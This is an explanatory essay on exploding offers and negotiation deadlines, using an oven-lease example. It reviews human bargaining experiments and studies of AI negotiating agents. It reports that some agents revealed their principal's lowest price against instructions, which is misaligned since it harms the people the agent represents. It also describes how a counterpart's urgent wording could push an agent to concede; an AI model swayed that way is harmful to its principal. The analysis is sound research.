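The three groups behaved similarly in their first five markets, but two of them then learned to wait. In the third, where acceptance was binding and firms could choose whether to make exploding offers, nearly every firm made one in nearly every market. That group's sessions had about 44 offers before period 7 in the last five markets, compared with 12 under each of the other two sets of rules.

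The loss in total payoff was modest. Markets with binding exploding offers reached 93% of the maximum, compared with 96% with open offers and 98% when applicants could back out. But a random assignment would have reached 75%, so there wasn't much room to do badly. (The 98% leaves out one session in which an applicant refused every offer.)

The effect on individual players was larger. Compared with the open-offer markets, the best firm earned 16% less, while the second-worst firm earned 45% more because it hired good applicants before anyone knew how good they were. The two best applicants ended up with firms about 10% worse, and a middling applicant gained 49%. Exploding offers helped some of those who would have lost in a fair comparison, so the bakery owner has reason to be suspicious of a firm that insists on an exploding offer.

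Top firms made exploding offers too, which Niederle and Roth attribute to the danger of waiting. Once a few applicants are willing to accept early, weak firms can hire them before strong firms make offers, so strong firms have to move early as well. The same could happen between sellers' agents. A leasing firm that would otherwise leave its quotes open for a week may shorten that deadline if rivals' 10-minute offers are taking its customers before they compare quotes.

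When applicants could back out after accepting, at least two-thirds of firms still made exploding offers, but these did much less harm because an early acceptance was no longer binding. Some real markets also let applicants back out. More than 350 American universities have signed up to a resolution that lets a graduate student who accepts an early offer withdraw by April 15. The professional bodies for gastroenterology adopted a similar rule before they restarted their central matching system in 2006, and 121 of 154 eligible training programmes took part. Law students seeking clerkships with federal judges, however, almost never go back on an acceptance, and judges have repeatedly drifted towards hiring up to two years ahead.

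### Do people accept because they feel rushed?

A countdown might also work by preventing people from thinking clearly. *Take it or leave it* (Sugden, Wang and Zizzo, 2019) tested this with 209 participants at the University of East Anglia. In each of 30 tasks, a participant had 10 points to buy an item and kept whatever was left. Six prices appeared one after another. Five were random between 0 and 10. The other, which was always among the first three to appear, was random between 0 and 4. In half of the tasks, this low offer disappeared after 4 or 12 seconds, when the next price came up. The other prices stayed available to the end.

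Sugden and colleagues estimated how often people took the expiring offer when accepting and refusing were worth the same on average. A rate above 50% means people preferred the certain price to the gamble of looking further. A second experiment, with 136 participants, tested more time limits.

| Seconds to decide | Accepted, first experiment | Accepted, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | not tested | 31.6% |
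| 4 | 55.1% | 52.3% |
| 8 | not tested | 55.3% |
| 12 | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| 18 | not tested | 61.1% |

People with more time were generally more likely to accept, the opposite of what Sugden and colleagues had predicted. They guess that looking longer at a definite price makes the uncertainty of the other prices more unpleasant. They also expected that people who would never learn the later prices would accept more often, because they would be spared regret, but found no such effect.

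At two seconds, many participants were apparently still deciding when the offer vanished. This result is the closest to the bakery owner's situation, because if her window is too short, she will often miss the deal rather than accept a bad one. The comparison is limited because the participants had to judge only a single number, while she has 4,800 words. Still, the experiment suggests that an expiry can work on people who are thinking clearly, by stopping them from comparing alternatives.

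Earlier experiments that Sugden and colleagues review had mixed results, so it isn't safe to assume that most people will accept an offer because it is about to expire. Huck and Wallace found that buyers searched too little when the first shop's offer was time-limited, though many seem not to have realised that the shop might charge less on a second visit. Brown, Viriyavipart and Wang found that buyers turned down expiring offers more often than a program using the best search strategy would.

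### When an exploding offer backfires

People who do accept may hold the pressure against the other side. *Exploding Offers Can Blow Up in More Than One Way* (Lau, Bart and colleagues, 2014) examined this with hiring games in which candidates could respond after taking a job. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the business school's magazine, 102 MBA students played one game in which an accepted offer paid €80 to both the employer and the candidate. The candidate had a 50% chance of getting a second offer worth €200, and the employer could demand an answer before or after the candidate knew whether that offer would come. A candidate who accepted the employer's offer then had to add €40 to the employer's payoff or subtract €40 from it, at no personal cost.

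In a first study, of MBA students, candidates punished 55% of exploding offers and 10% of extended ones. In a second study, with a more general group, they punished 39% and 6%. Only 32% of the MBA students accepted an exploding offer, which is unsurprising because accepting paid €80 and waiting was worth €100 on average. Even so, 39% of employers in the first study and 55% in the second made exploding offers. The employers who made them tended to be people who would have accepted one themselves.

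An employer making an exploding offer to the MBA students could expect about €24, based on a 32% chance of a deal worth €76 after rewards and punishments. An extended offer was worth about €56, if candidates took the job whenever nothing better came. These conditions were unfavorable to exploding offers, because punishment was free and the offer was poor to begin with. The leasing firm may worry less about resentment, although an annoyed customer can still decline to renew after three years. It has even less reason to worry if the owner's agent accepts and she never learns there was a countdown.

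### Honest reasons for a short offer

An open offer gives the owner a valuable option, and the firm is paid nothing for it. While it waits, the firm risks turning away another customer for its last oven, and it also risks a change in prices. Suppose the market rent has an even chance of rising or falling by $30 a month within a week. If it rises, the owner takes the old offer and the firm loses $30 a month compared with the new rent. If it falls, she asks for a new quote. Keeping the offer open therefore costs the firm $15 a month on average.

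Sellers and employers may also need time to approach somebody else if an offer is turned down. Niederle and Roth describe how American hospitals tried in the 1940s to keep offers to new doctors open for longer. A hospital couldn't hire more doctors than it had posts, so it had to make offers one after another, and long waits left too little time to fill the posts. Graduate schools can allow longer deadlines because they make many offers at once and can accept a few more or fewer students than planned.

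Fast agents could ease this problem, because a firm can get through a list of 20 customers in minutes if each agent answers at once. But if each customer needs a day to approve, three customers in a row can tie up one oven for three days. Slower approval therefore gives the firm a better excuse for a short deadline.

### How to tell whether a deadline is real

The owner's agent can start by asking why the offer expires when it does. Bearden, one of the researchers behind the hiring games, advises employers to explain their deadlines, partly because doing so may make them notice how selfish a reason sounds. A good reason should also fit the length of the deadline. If the firm's lender changes its rates every evening, the firm has a good reason to end its offer that evening, but not after 10 minutes.

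Sellers can invent reasons for a deadline. Armstrong and Zhou quote the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who found a vacuum cleaner company training its salespeople to say that company policy forbade a second visit. They also note that a false deadline can be profitable even if only some customers believe it. Inventing a deadline may be illegal, but customers have to discover that it was false before they can challenge it.

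Another easy test is to ask for more time, which the agent can offer to pay for. In the example with one rival quote, holding the $640 offer open is worth up to $8 a month to the owner, or $288 over the lease. If the firm agrees, the deadline was flexible. If it refuses, she has learned little, because even a firm with plenty of ovens in stock would prefer that she didn't compare. Holding the offer open would leave the firm only a 60% chance of earning its extra $140 a month. That is an expected loss of $56 a month, far more than the $8 she would pay at most.

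The agent can also ask what the rent will be tomorrow and try to get a maximum in writing. A written maximum protects her if the firm might charge more when she returns, and a firm that expects to have ovens tomorrow should be able to quote a price.

The most direct test is to let the deadline pass, which risks losing the offer. Let *q* be the chance that the firm would still lease at $640 tomorrow. If she waits, she expects $68 with probability *q* and $50 otherwise, so waiting beats taking $60 now if

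50 + 18*q* > 60

which means that *q* must be above 56%. If her agent can get three rival quotes tomorrow, she should wait whatever *q* is, because those quotes alone are worth $75.

An agent that buys often can estimate *q* by letting some offers on unimportant purchases lapse, asking again the next day, and recording what happens. If a supplier renewed 18 of its last 20 expired offers at the same price, its next deadline probably isn't firm. A bakery that leases one oven every few years can't build such a record, but a company whose agents serve thousands of bakeries could.

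## What do deadlines do to human negotiators?

The leasing firm's 10-minute expiry applied to a single offer. More often, a deadline applies to the whole negotiation, and both sides can keep trading offers until it arrives. Most of the evidence on such deadlines comes from people bargaining for themselves.

A deadline can hurt the bakery owner in three ways. She may concede too much. If she gives up $20 a month to get the deal done, she loses $720 over the lease and the firm gains it. The talks may also fail, which costs the two sides the whole $7,200 surplus. Or they may sign a lease that could have been better for both. Suppose having the oven serviced in the afternoon, when she isn't baking, is worth $50 a month to her and would cost the firm $15. If neither side has time to bring this up, they miss a joint gain of $35 a month, or $1,260 over the lease, and probably never notice.

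### Agreements in the last few seconds

People tend to settle close to the deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% of cases settled in the last 30 days before the trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker (1988) found the same pattern, known as the deadline effect, in laboratory bargaining. The terms people agreed on depended on the details of the experiment, but the tendency to settle near the deadline was much more consistent.

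An experiment at Bilkent University in Turkey, which built on the 1988 work, shows how large the effect can be. In 2014 and 2015, 360 students worked in pairs, playing department heads who had to divide a salary budget. A general knowledge quiz decided who was the higher performer in each pair. That player could claim two-thirds of the budget because the company had divided an earlier budget that way, while the other could argue for half. They exchanged offers and messages by computer, bargained only once, and earned nothing from the budget if time ran out. On average, students earned enough to buy a week of lunches at the student cafeteria.

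| | 10 minutes to agree | 90 seconds to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that failed to agree | 4.5% | 31.4% |
| Average number of proposals per pair | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| Agreements in the last tenth of the time | 41% | 73% |
| Agreements in the last five seconds | 31% | 50% |
| Higher performer's average share | 59% | 60% |

Each side has reason to wait, because delaying a concession doesn't make it any larger and the other side may give way in the meantime. People settle sooner when they lose something by waiting. In *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky found that the deadline effect was weaker when the amount to be divided shrank over time.

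Sterbenz and Phillips (2001) delayed every proposal by a random amount, so people couldn't rely on a last-second offer arriving. They found that agreements bunched less at the end, although whoever moved first gained an advantage. Agents' messages arrive almost instantly, so this risk gives agents less reason to settle early.

Late agreement is a particular problem for someone who has to approve the result. If the owner must sign by five o'clock and the agents settle five seconds before, she has no time to review the deal, even though nobody set a short expiry on any offer.

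### Concessions and failed deals

*The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher, Gillespie and Champagne, 1998), a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, found that high time pressure generally made negotiators concede more, cooperate more and reach agreement more often. An earlier meta-analysis of 25 years of bargaining experiments compared eight influences on how much people conceded and how long they took, and time pressure was among the stronger ones.

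Time pressure changed people's strategies more when the deadline was close and when the negotiation was simple. It had less effect when the opponent was tough and inflexible, and it increased cooperation less when people had an incentive to perform well. A real lease is complicated and involves real money, so the average result may overstate how much more cooperative a deadline would make the owner.

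In the Bilkent results, by contrast, shorter deadlines made agreement less likely. Pairs with 90 seconds were seven times as likely to fail to agree as pairs with 10 minutes, and with 45 seconds the failure rate rose to 38%. Lack of time to type doesn't explain this, because pairs with 90 seconds still exchanged about five proposals. They also started about as far apart as the pairs with 10 minutes. Those who reached agreement had conceded about as much as people with more time, and the average split hardly changed. The short deadline seems to have given people less time to make the same concessions without making them more willing to concede. It probably reduced agreement most among pairs whose first proposals were far apart, though the evidence for that is weaker.

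A single yes-or-no decision can go wrong in the same way. Sutter, Kocher and Strauss studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. Under tight time pressure, responders rejected about 60% of offers, compared with 20% without it. The difference disappeared after they had played several times, so the effect may matter less for a purchasing manager who negotiates every week than for the bakery owner.

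Studies may disagree partly because their negotiators wanted different things. Carnevale and Lawler (1986), in *Time Pressure and the Development of Integrative Agreements in Bilateral Negotiations*, varied how long people had to negotiate and whether they cared only about their own result or were more cooperative. Time pressure led to failed deals and poor outcomes only among the individualistic negotiators. Two strangers negotiating rent are probably closer to the individualistic group.

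The effect of time pressure also depends on whether negotiators answer to someone else. In *Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation*, Mosterd and Rutte used a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both suffer if neither does. Time pressure made people less competitive when they bargained for themselves and more competitive when they had to answer to constituents. A deadline that makes the bakery owner less competitive might therefore make a salesperson who has to justify the rent to a manager more competitive.

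### When only one side makes the offers

In the Bilkent experiment, the deadline didn't favour either side, perhaps because both could make offers until the end. Gneezy and colleagues studied a game in which only one side could make offers. A proposer had 25 tokens, worth five cents each, and offered some of them to a responder. If the responder refused, the proposer had to either raise the offer by at least one token or end the game, leaving both players with nothing.

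In theory, a purely selfish proposer with no deadline should keep raising the offer until the responder gets 24 of the 25 tokens, because keeping one token is better than keeping none. With a deadline, the same proposer can wait until the last moment, offer one token and keep 24, because the responder has no time left to hold out for more.

Each of the 96 participants, most of them students in the Boston area, played 25 rounds, and the pairs changed every round. Failed games count as zero in the last two columns below, so those columns show how much each player could expect to earn.

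| Time limit | Games ending in a deal | Average accepted offer (tokens) | Responder's average earnings | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 13.3 | 11.7 | 10.2 |
| Three minutes | 80% | 11.5 | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| One minute | 78% | 10.5 | 8.2 | 11.3 |

The shift is in the direction the theory predicts, but far smaller. With a one-minute limit, responders earned an average of 3.4 fewer tokens per game, while proposers earned only 1.1 more. The rest was lost when deals failed. A side that controls the offers can therefore profit from a deadline even though the deadline wastes part of the surplus.

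Responders did worse in another version, where the proposer could abandon the first responder and bargain with a second. With a three-minute deadline, experienced players accepted an average of 7.1 tokens, or 28% of the total. A bakery owner is in a similar position if her app lets her accept or decline an offer but not counter it, and the firm has another customer waiting.

### Trades that nobody has time to find

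Afternoon servicing comes up only if the two sides discuss more than the rent. The owner has to explain what would help her, and the firm has to realise that it can provide this cheaply. *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation* (2003), by the psychologist Carsten De Dreu, examined whether time pressure discourages this kind of thinking. De Dreu's theory was that rushed negotiators process information less carefully and rely more on shortcuts, such as a stereotype of the other side, when deciding what to demand. Two studies supported the theory, and people under time pressure agreed on fewer mutually beneficial trades.

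This harm is easy to miss because the talks succeed and the rent may look fair. In a review of research on negotiation, De Dreu (2014) concludes that mutual respect and a lack of pressure help both sides find joint gains. The review also describes how negotiators fill gaps in their knowledge from their own point of view. For example, a hurried leasing firm focused on rent might assume that the owner cares only about rent too.

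Having time to reach an impasse can also help negotiators. In *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), Harinck and De Dreu found that people reached early impasses more often under low time pressure than under high. But these impasses also led people who had at first done little to find joint gains to start looking for them. A deadline that prevents an impasse may also prevent this search, which is a reason not to judge a negotiation by how smoothly it runs.

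### Should a negotiator reveal her deadline?

Moore (2004), in *Myopic prediction, self-destructive secrecy, and the unexpected benefits of revealing final deadlines*, argues that hiding a final deadline is a mistake, because the deadline ends the talks for both sides. Suppose the owner needs a lease by Friday and the leasing firm thinks it has two weeks. Many negotiators would keep quiet about Friday, because being in a hurry looks like a weakness. But if Friday passes without a lease, the firm also loses its share of the surplus, and it can't take that into account if it doesn't know about the deadline.

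In an invented example, the firm opens at $690 a month on Monday and plans to come down by $9 a day, reaching $600 after 10 days. By Friday it has reached $654, and the owner has to take that or go without. If she reveals her deadline and the firm fits the same concessions into four days, the rent falls to $600. Hiding the deadline then costs her $54 a month, or $1,944 over the lease. The Bilkent results make it somewhat plausible that the firm would concede faster, since pairs who agreed within 90 seconds had conceded about as much as pairs with 10 minutes. But many pairs with 90 seconds didn't agree at all, so disclosing the deadline very late might not help much.

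Hiding a deadline works no better in a theoretical model where both sides have private deadlines and can make offers at any time. A reasonable offer would suggest that the side making it has an early deadline, so both sides wait until the first deadline arrives. The side that faces it then gives up everything. Real people don't bargain so ruthlessly, but the model shows that a hidden deadline still creates pressure.

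Gino and Moore (2008), in *Why Negotiators Should Reveal Their Deadlines*, asked whether revealing a deadline also helps people in a weak position. Their experiment, also described in *Effects of Revealing Final Deadlines on Negotiation Outcomes*, varied the time pressure, whether the other side knew about it, and how good each side's outside option was. Revealing a final deadline helped negotiators whether their outside options were strong or weak.

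That result needs some caution because Francesca Gino ran the study and collected and analysed the data, according to a note Moore posted in 2024. A Harvard investigation concluded that Gino had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The data from this experiment are public, and the case for disclosure also rests on the 2004 paper, which Moore wrote alone. But the claim that even weak negotiators should disclose is less secure than the basic argument.

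### What the owner's agent should disclose

An agent can state a deadline in its first message, without the reluctance that stops many people. Whether it should depends on what happens to the firm when the date passes. *Tik tok tactics*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, distinguishes final deadlines, which hurt all parties, from delays that hurt only one side. Friday's deadline ends the deal for the firm too, but only the owner loses $60 a day to the failing oven, so mentioning that loss would just give the firm a reason to stall.

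Stalling can work even on people who aren't in a hurry. Duke Fuqua's *When Waiting Pays* describes three studies in which people bargained over mugs, tumblers and USB drives. An unexpected delay made buyers more likely to buy, and a 90-second delay sometimes also raised the price. One of the researchers suggests that buyers who have put time and effort into a purchase see it differently.

The agent should also give the date without the reason for it. If it mentions the school contract, the firm learns that repairing the old oven is no longer a real alternative and could ask for more than $700 a month. The date alone reveals much less, although the firm may doubt it, because buyers, like sellers, can invent deadlines.

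Disclosing even a credible deadline can help the firm if the firm makes the last offer, because it can then time an ultimatum for when the owner has to decide. Disclosure is therefore safer when the owner's agent can make counteroffers and already has another quote.

Brexit shows how a deadline that everyone knows about can still favour one side. As Esade recounts, EU leaders refused to negotiate with Britain until it gave formal notice that it was leaving, which started a two-year countdown. This shifted the balance of power towards the EU. The owner's situation differs from Britain's because her deadline is already set, so she can't decide whether to start the countdown, only whether the firm knows about it.

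She can also choose which date to give. If she has to sign by five o'clock on Friday and needs a day before that to read the lease and speak to her accountant, her agent should tell the firm that the terms must be final by Thursday afternoon. The agents may still settle in the last five seconds, but she will have until Friday to decide.

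## How do AI agents respond to deadlines and fast offers?

Under a deadline, people often settle in the last few seconds or fail to agree. An AI agent can't get flustered, but it can lose track of the time, take the first offer, or concede too much because somebody told it to hurry. Researchers have looked for each of these faults in simulated negotiations. Most of the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the newest from the first half of 2026, so the results may not describe current agents well.

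### Agents that ran out of time

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer, one as the hiring manager and one as the candidate. They negotiated several issues, such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, and each had a private table showing what every option was worth to it. Their preferences were opposed on some issues and the same on others. They could also both gain by trading one issue against another, as the bakery and the leasing firm could with afternoon servicing.

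The agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate. To imitate speech, the researchers deducted time for every message at 150 words a minute, so a typical message of about 90 words took 36 seconds. The agents knew this rule but had no clock. In one version, the researchers stated the limit once, at the start. In another, they also showed the remaining seconds with every message. They ran 100 negotiations for each combination of version and time limit.

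In the main results, GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, closed 12 of 300 deals (4%) when the time limit was stated once and 97 (32%) with the countdown. When the researchers limited the number of turns instead of seconds, it closed between 98% and 100% of deals, even with only five turns.

Without a countdown, the timed agents exchanged 6.7 messages on average. Five were nearly always enough to reach a deal under a turn limit, so the timed agents had enough turns. The results under the two kinds of limit probably differed because an agent can count the turns in a conversation, but the text doesn't show how many seconds have passed. Agents could have estimated the time from the number of words, but they rarely acted as if they had.

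These agents didn't rush into bad deals. Opening offers and final payoffs were worth nearly the same with and without the countdown, and agents were still more likely to accept a better offer. They accepted 4.5% of offers with the countdown, compared with 0.6% without it, but mostly they kept bargaining until the time ran out. An agent like this is more likely to lose the bakery owner a good lease than to commit her to a bad one. At a rent of $620 a month, losing the lease would cost her $2,880, unless the firm was willing to resume talks the next day.

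### A countdown, a reminder or a nudge

In another version, a fixed message replaced the countdown. At every turn, it told agents that the deadline was approaching and to act with urgency, but not how much time was left. Agents closed more deals with this message than with the countdown. They could evidently settle quickly when told to, but they didn't reliably infer from the seconds remaining that they should.

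This could also be a weakness, because the line appeared in front of the other agent's message, where a dishonest counterpart could easily write something similar. If the leasing firm's agent said at every turn that time was short when its offer was good for a month, the owner's agent might accept a rent it would otherwise have bargained down. Every deadline in this experiment was real, so hurrying was the right response, and the results can't show how often a false deadline would work.

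In May 2026, Sehgal and colleagues tried two more kinds of help on three models. Repeating the original limit at every turn raised the share of deals from 40% to 47% for GPT-4.1 and from 2% to 7% for GPT-5.1-chat-latest, but it didn't help GPT-5 mini. The countdown did much better with all three. The researchers also told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time before each move, which had very different effects:

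| Model | Limit stated once | Countdown | Told to track the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 70.3% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.3% | 35.3% | 14.3% |

Once the researchers removed the speaking delay, telling GPT-5 mini to track the time made it close far fewer deals. It closed between 21% and 60%, depending on the time limit, compared with at least 95% without the instruction. Nobody knows why the same instruction helps one model and hurts another. A company that changes the model behind its agents would have to retest how they handle deadlines.

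### How far these results carry over

The first round of experiments covered ten models and settings, all from the 2025 generation.

| Model | Deals closed, limit stated once | Deals closed, countdown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 4.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
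| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 0% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 0% | 3.0% |

Five of the ten differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4.1 did best, although it was the oldest OpenAI model in the group. Some of the other models spent much of their time reasoning before they wrote anything, and GPT-5 sent only about 2.5 messages per negotiation. An agent that reasons for longer can negotiate worse when time limits are short.

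When a model closed almost no deals in either version, the experiment can't show whether the cause was a poor sense of time or poor bargaining. This is also true of a second, harder negotiation, in which GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed no deals without a countdown and at most 5% with one. The experiment also had no human comparison. In the Bilkent experiment, 69% of pairs reached agreement within 90 seconds, but they only had to divide one sum of money.

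The speaking delay matters most for the oven lease, because agents that exchange text don't need one. Sehgal and colleagues also ran the job negotiation without it. With a 30-second limit, agents reached a deal in 1% of negotiations without a countdown and 84% with one. With 60 seconds, the figures were 83% and 96%, and from two minutes upwards nearly every negotiation ended in a deal either way. Without the delay, the problem mostly occurs at very short limits, such as the offers lasting a few seconds that agents make practical. The leasing firm's 10-minute limit would give both agents ample time, but would be too short for the owner.

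### Taking the first offer

An agent can also finish too early. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered Mexican food or hired contractors through businesses' agents. A customer's agent could search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

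Every model favoured the first proposal it received. Agents chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors. It chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time.

Whether accepting the first proposal is a mistake depends on what the later ones offered. Bansal and colleagues used three identical businesses in a separate test of whether agents preferred those at the top of a list, but they don't say outright whether the proposals in the test of first offers were identical too. If they were, the customer lost nothing when the agent took the first. But an agent that accepts before seeing the other offers has no way to compare them, so never waiting would be a bad habit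 in a market where offers differ.

In the oven example, the best of three rival quotes was worth $75 a month to the owner on average. If her agent took whichever quote arrived first, she would get $50 a month on average and lose $900 over the lease. The loss could grow once sellers noticed what the agent was doing. A firm facing such an agent can win the deal by replying before its rivals, without making an exploding offer.

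When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results in the simulated market from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a poor early proposal, which it then accepts. But longer lists also give the model more text to process, so the preference for early proposals may explain only part of the fall.

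In another test, the search tool returned the three best matches for each request. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then got better results for their customers than a random choice among businesses that met every requirement would have. They almost certainly compared prices in some way, perhaps by asking about them before any formal proposal arrived, so an agent that accepts the first proposal may still have considered the alternatives.

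### Noticing that the other side is in a hurry

Bargaining theory predicts that the more patient side gets a better deal, so an agent that recognised a hurried counterpart could hold out for more. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test of this. In the study, 13 language models each bargained over a single price in 1,800 simulated negotiations. The newest, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were current in May 2026.

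The counterpart was a program with fixed rules, a private limit price and a hidden urgency between 0 and 1. With each counteroffer, it closed part of the gap between its last price and its limit. The share it closed was 12% plus 28% times its urgency, before adjustments for its temperament and the agent's concessions. Suppose the leasing firm worked like this, had just asked for $690 a month and would go as low as $500. Without those adjustments, its next offer would be about $641 at an urgency of 0.5 and $625 at 0.8. An urgent counterpart also opened closer to its limit and accepted offers more readily.

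In one set of negotiations, the researchers raised the counterpart's urgency and kept the limit prices the same. The table shows how much of the surplus some of the agents got, counting failed negotiations as zero. The last two rows show results for simple programs that give up a fixed fraction of their remaining room at each offer, whatever the counterpart does.

| Agent | Usual urgency | Higher urgency |
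|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.0% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 57.7% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.8% | 19.1% |
| Concedes 30% each time | 38.3% | 39.1% |
| Concedes 1% each time | 25.6% | 29.0% |

Most of the language models gained between zero and five percentage points when their counterpart was in a hurry. Simple programs also gained one to three points, because an urgent counterpart gives more away without being pushed. So there is little sign that most of the models recognised the hurry and took advantage of it. Claude Opus 4.6, which gained nearly nine points, may have done so.

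The owner's hurry can cost her money even if the firm's agent never notices it, because her own agent may make bigger concessions to get the oven soon.

The models' estimates about the counterpart didn't improve as the talks went on, and accurate estimates didn't guarantee good results. GPT-4o mini's estimates of urgency were among the most accurate, but it failed to reach a deal in nearly half of the negotiations where one was possible, and it got the smallest share of the surplus.

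Some models benefited more from facts about their counterpart than from probabilities. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit price, urgency and temperament, the gap between its results and those of a near-optimal strategy shrank by only 1%. The gap disappeared when they revealed the actual values. Knowing the limit price probably accounts for most of that improvement.

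The researchers also reversed the test for three models, so that the agent was supposed to be in more of a hurry than its counterpart. Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus fell from 74% to 69%, Grok 4.20's fell from 61% to 60%, and GPT-4o mini's hardly changed. But the agents were not told about their own urgency. The drop probably reflects a less hurried counterpart, so it is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when its principal is pressed for time.

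These agents had a limited number of rounds and could see how many were left, and they rarely ran out. Every model except GPT-4o mini closed at least 95% of the possible deals. This fits the earlier result for turn limits and extends it to models from 2026.

### Does urgent language work on agents?

In the same experiment, some counterparts wrote messages that reflected their temperament and could include pressing remarks about time, while others always sounded neutral. All 13 language models got one to seven percentage points less of the surplus from the expressive counterparts than from the neutral ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led agents to concede too much and that pressure also made them bargain worse.

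Some of the gap in results against expressive counterparts may have nothing to do with language. Two of the three simple programs, which ignore messages, also did three to four points worse against these counterparts. The researchers drew separate scenarios for each kind of counterpart, so the expressive ones may have come with harder scenarios.

Most models did worst against a counterpart that always wrote in a tense, pressing tone, but that counterpart also bargained harder, so its tone may not have been the cause. The model that wrote its messages had instructions not to invent deadlines, so this didn't test false deadlines either.

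### Telling an agent to hurry

An owner who needs an oven soon may well say so in her instructions to her agent. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested how such instructions affected four small OpenAI models bargaining over a house: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini. The seller could accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer could pay no more than $235,000.

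In one scenario, the seller had plenty of interest and no reason to hurry. In another, there was a recession and the seller wanted to sell the house no matter what. When the agents also had details of the house and its neighbours, the median price was the same in both scenarios for three of the four models. With o4-mini, the desperate seller got a higher median price ($235,000) than the relaxed one ($226,300).

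These instructions changed both the time pressure and the seller's outside option, so they can't isolate the effect of time. But both changes should have lowered the desperate seller's price. When the price doesn't move at all, probably neither had much effect.

Shah and colleagues also compared when people and agents make their concessions. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers,

*y* = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*)

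where *x* is the turn, *y* is the offer and *a* sets how abruptly the offers change. The steep part of the curve lasts about 1.32/*a* turns. In a negotiation of *T* turns, the share of the time outside that steep part is

1 − 1.32/(*aT*)

The researchers use this to measure rigidity. A value near 1 means a negotiator holds firm, concedes in a short burst and then holds firm again, while a value near 0 means the negotiator concedes steadily throughout.

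Human buyers scored 0.64, which means they made their fastest concessions within about two of the 5.6 turns in an average negotiation. The models scored between 0.01 and 0.39 as buyers. Their fastest concessions were also slower than people's on a second measure, which combines the pace of the change with its size. As sellers, the models were much closer to people on both measures.

The models did well as buyers despite conceding steadily, which a counterpart can in principle exploit by waiting for the next concession. They settled between $225,000 and $228,500, while people settled at a median of $230,000. Sellers' agents often revealed their lowest price early, against their instructions, which probably mattered more than the timing of concessions.

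In an older experiment, an instruction to hurry did change the price. *LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model now several generations old. A seller and a buyer took turns making offers, and each knew the other's limit. The researchers told both agents either that they should be patient or that they were busy and wanted to close quickly, even at a slightly worse price.

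The seller, who always went first, got about 63% of the surplus when both sides were patient and 78% when both were busy. In Rubinstein's model, the first proposer gets a share of 1/(1 + *d*) when both sides have the same discount factor *d*, so these results correspond to discount factors of about 0.59 and 0.28. Nothing in the game penalized delay, so the discount factors only describe the prices that the agents reached. In the oven lease, the same change in the seller's share would raise the rent from $626 to $656 a month.

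Both sides always had the same instruction, so the experiment did not test what happens when a busy agent meets a patient one. In another version, both agents were busy but only the buyer knew the other side's limit, and the seller's advantage disappeared. The bakery owner might gain more by telling her agent what the firm's other customer pays than by telling it to be patient.

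## Do people check a deal before they approve it?

An agent that takes the first offer or misses a bad clause does less harm if its principal notices the problem before approving the deal. But checking takes time, and when an offer is about to expire, the delay can do more harm than the check prevents.

### When reading the lease pays

Suppose there is a chance *p* that the oven lease contains a clause that would cost the bakery owner *L*. If she reads the lease, she spots the clause with probability *d* and avoids the loss. Reading uses up time worth *c* to her. There is also a chance *q* that the offer lapses for good while she reads, and she then loses *S*, the amount by which this lease beats her next-best choice. Reading pays if

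*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *S*

Suppose 5% of leases contain such a clause, it costs $4,000, and she would catch it 60% of the time if she read the lease. Reading is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $4,000, or $120, and her time is worth $20. She could get another lease for $25 a month more, so losing this one would cost her $900 over 36 months.

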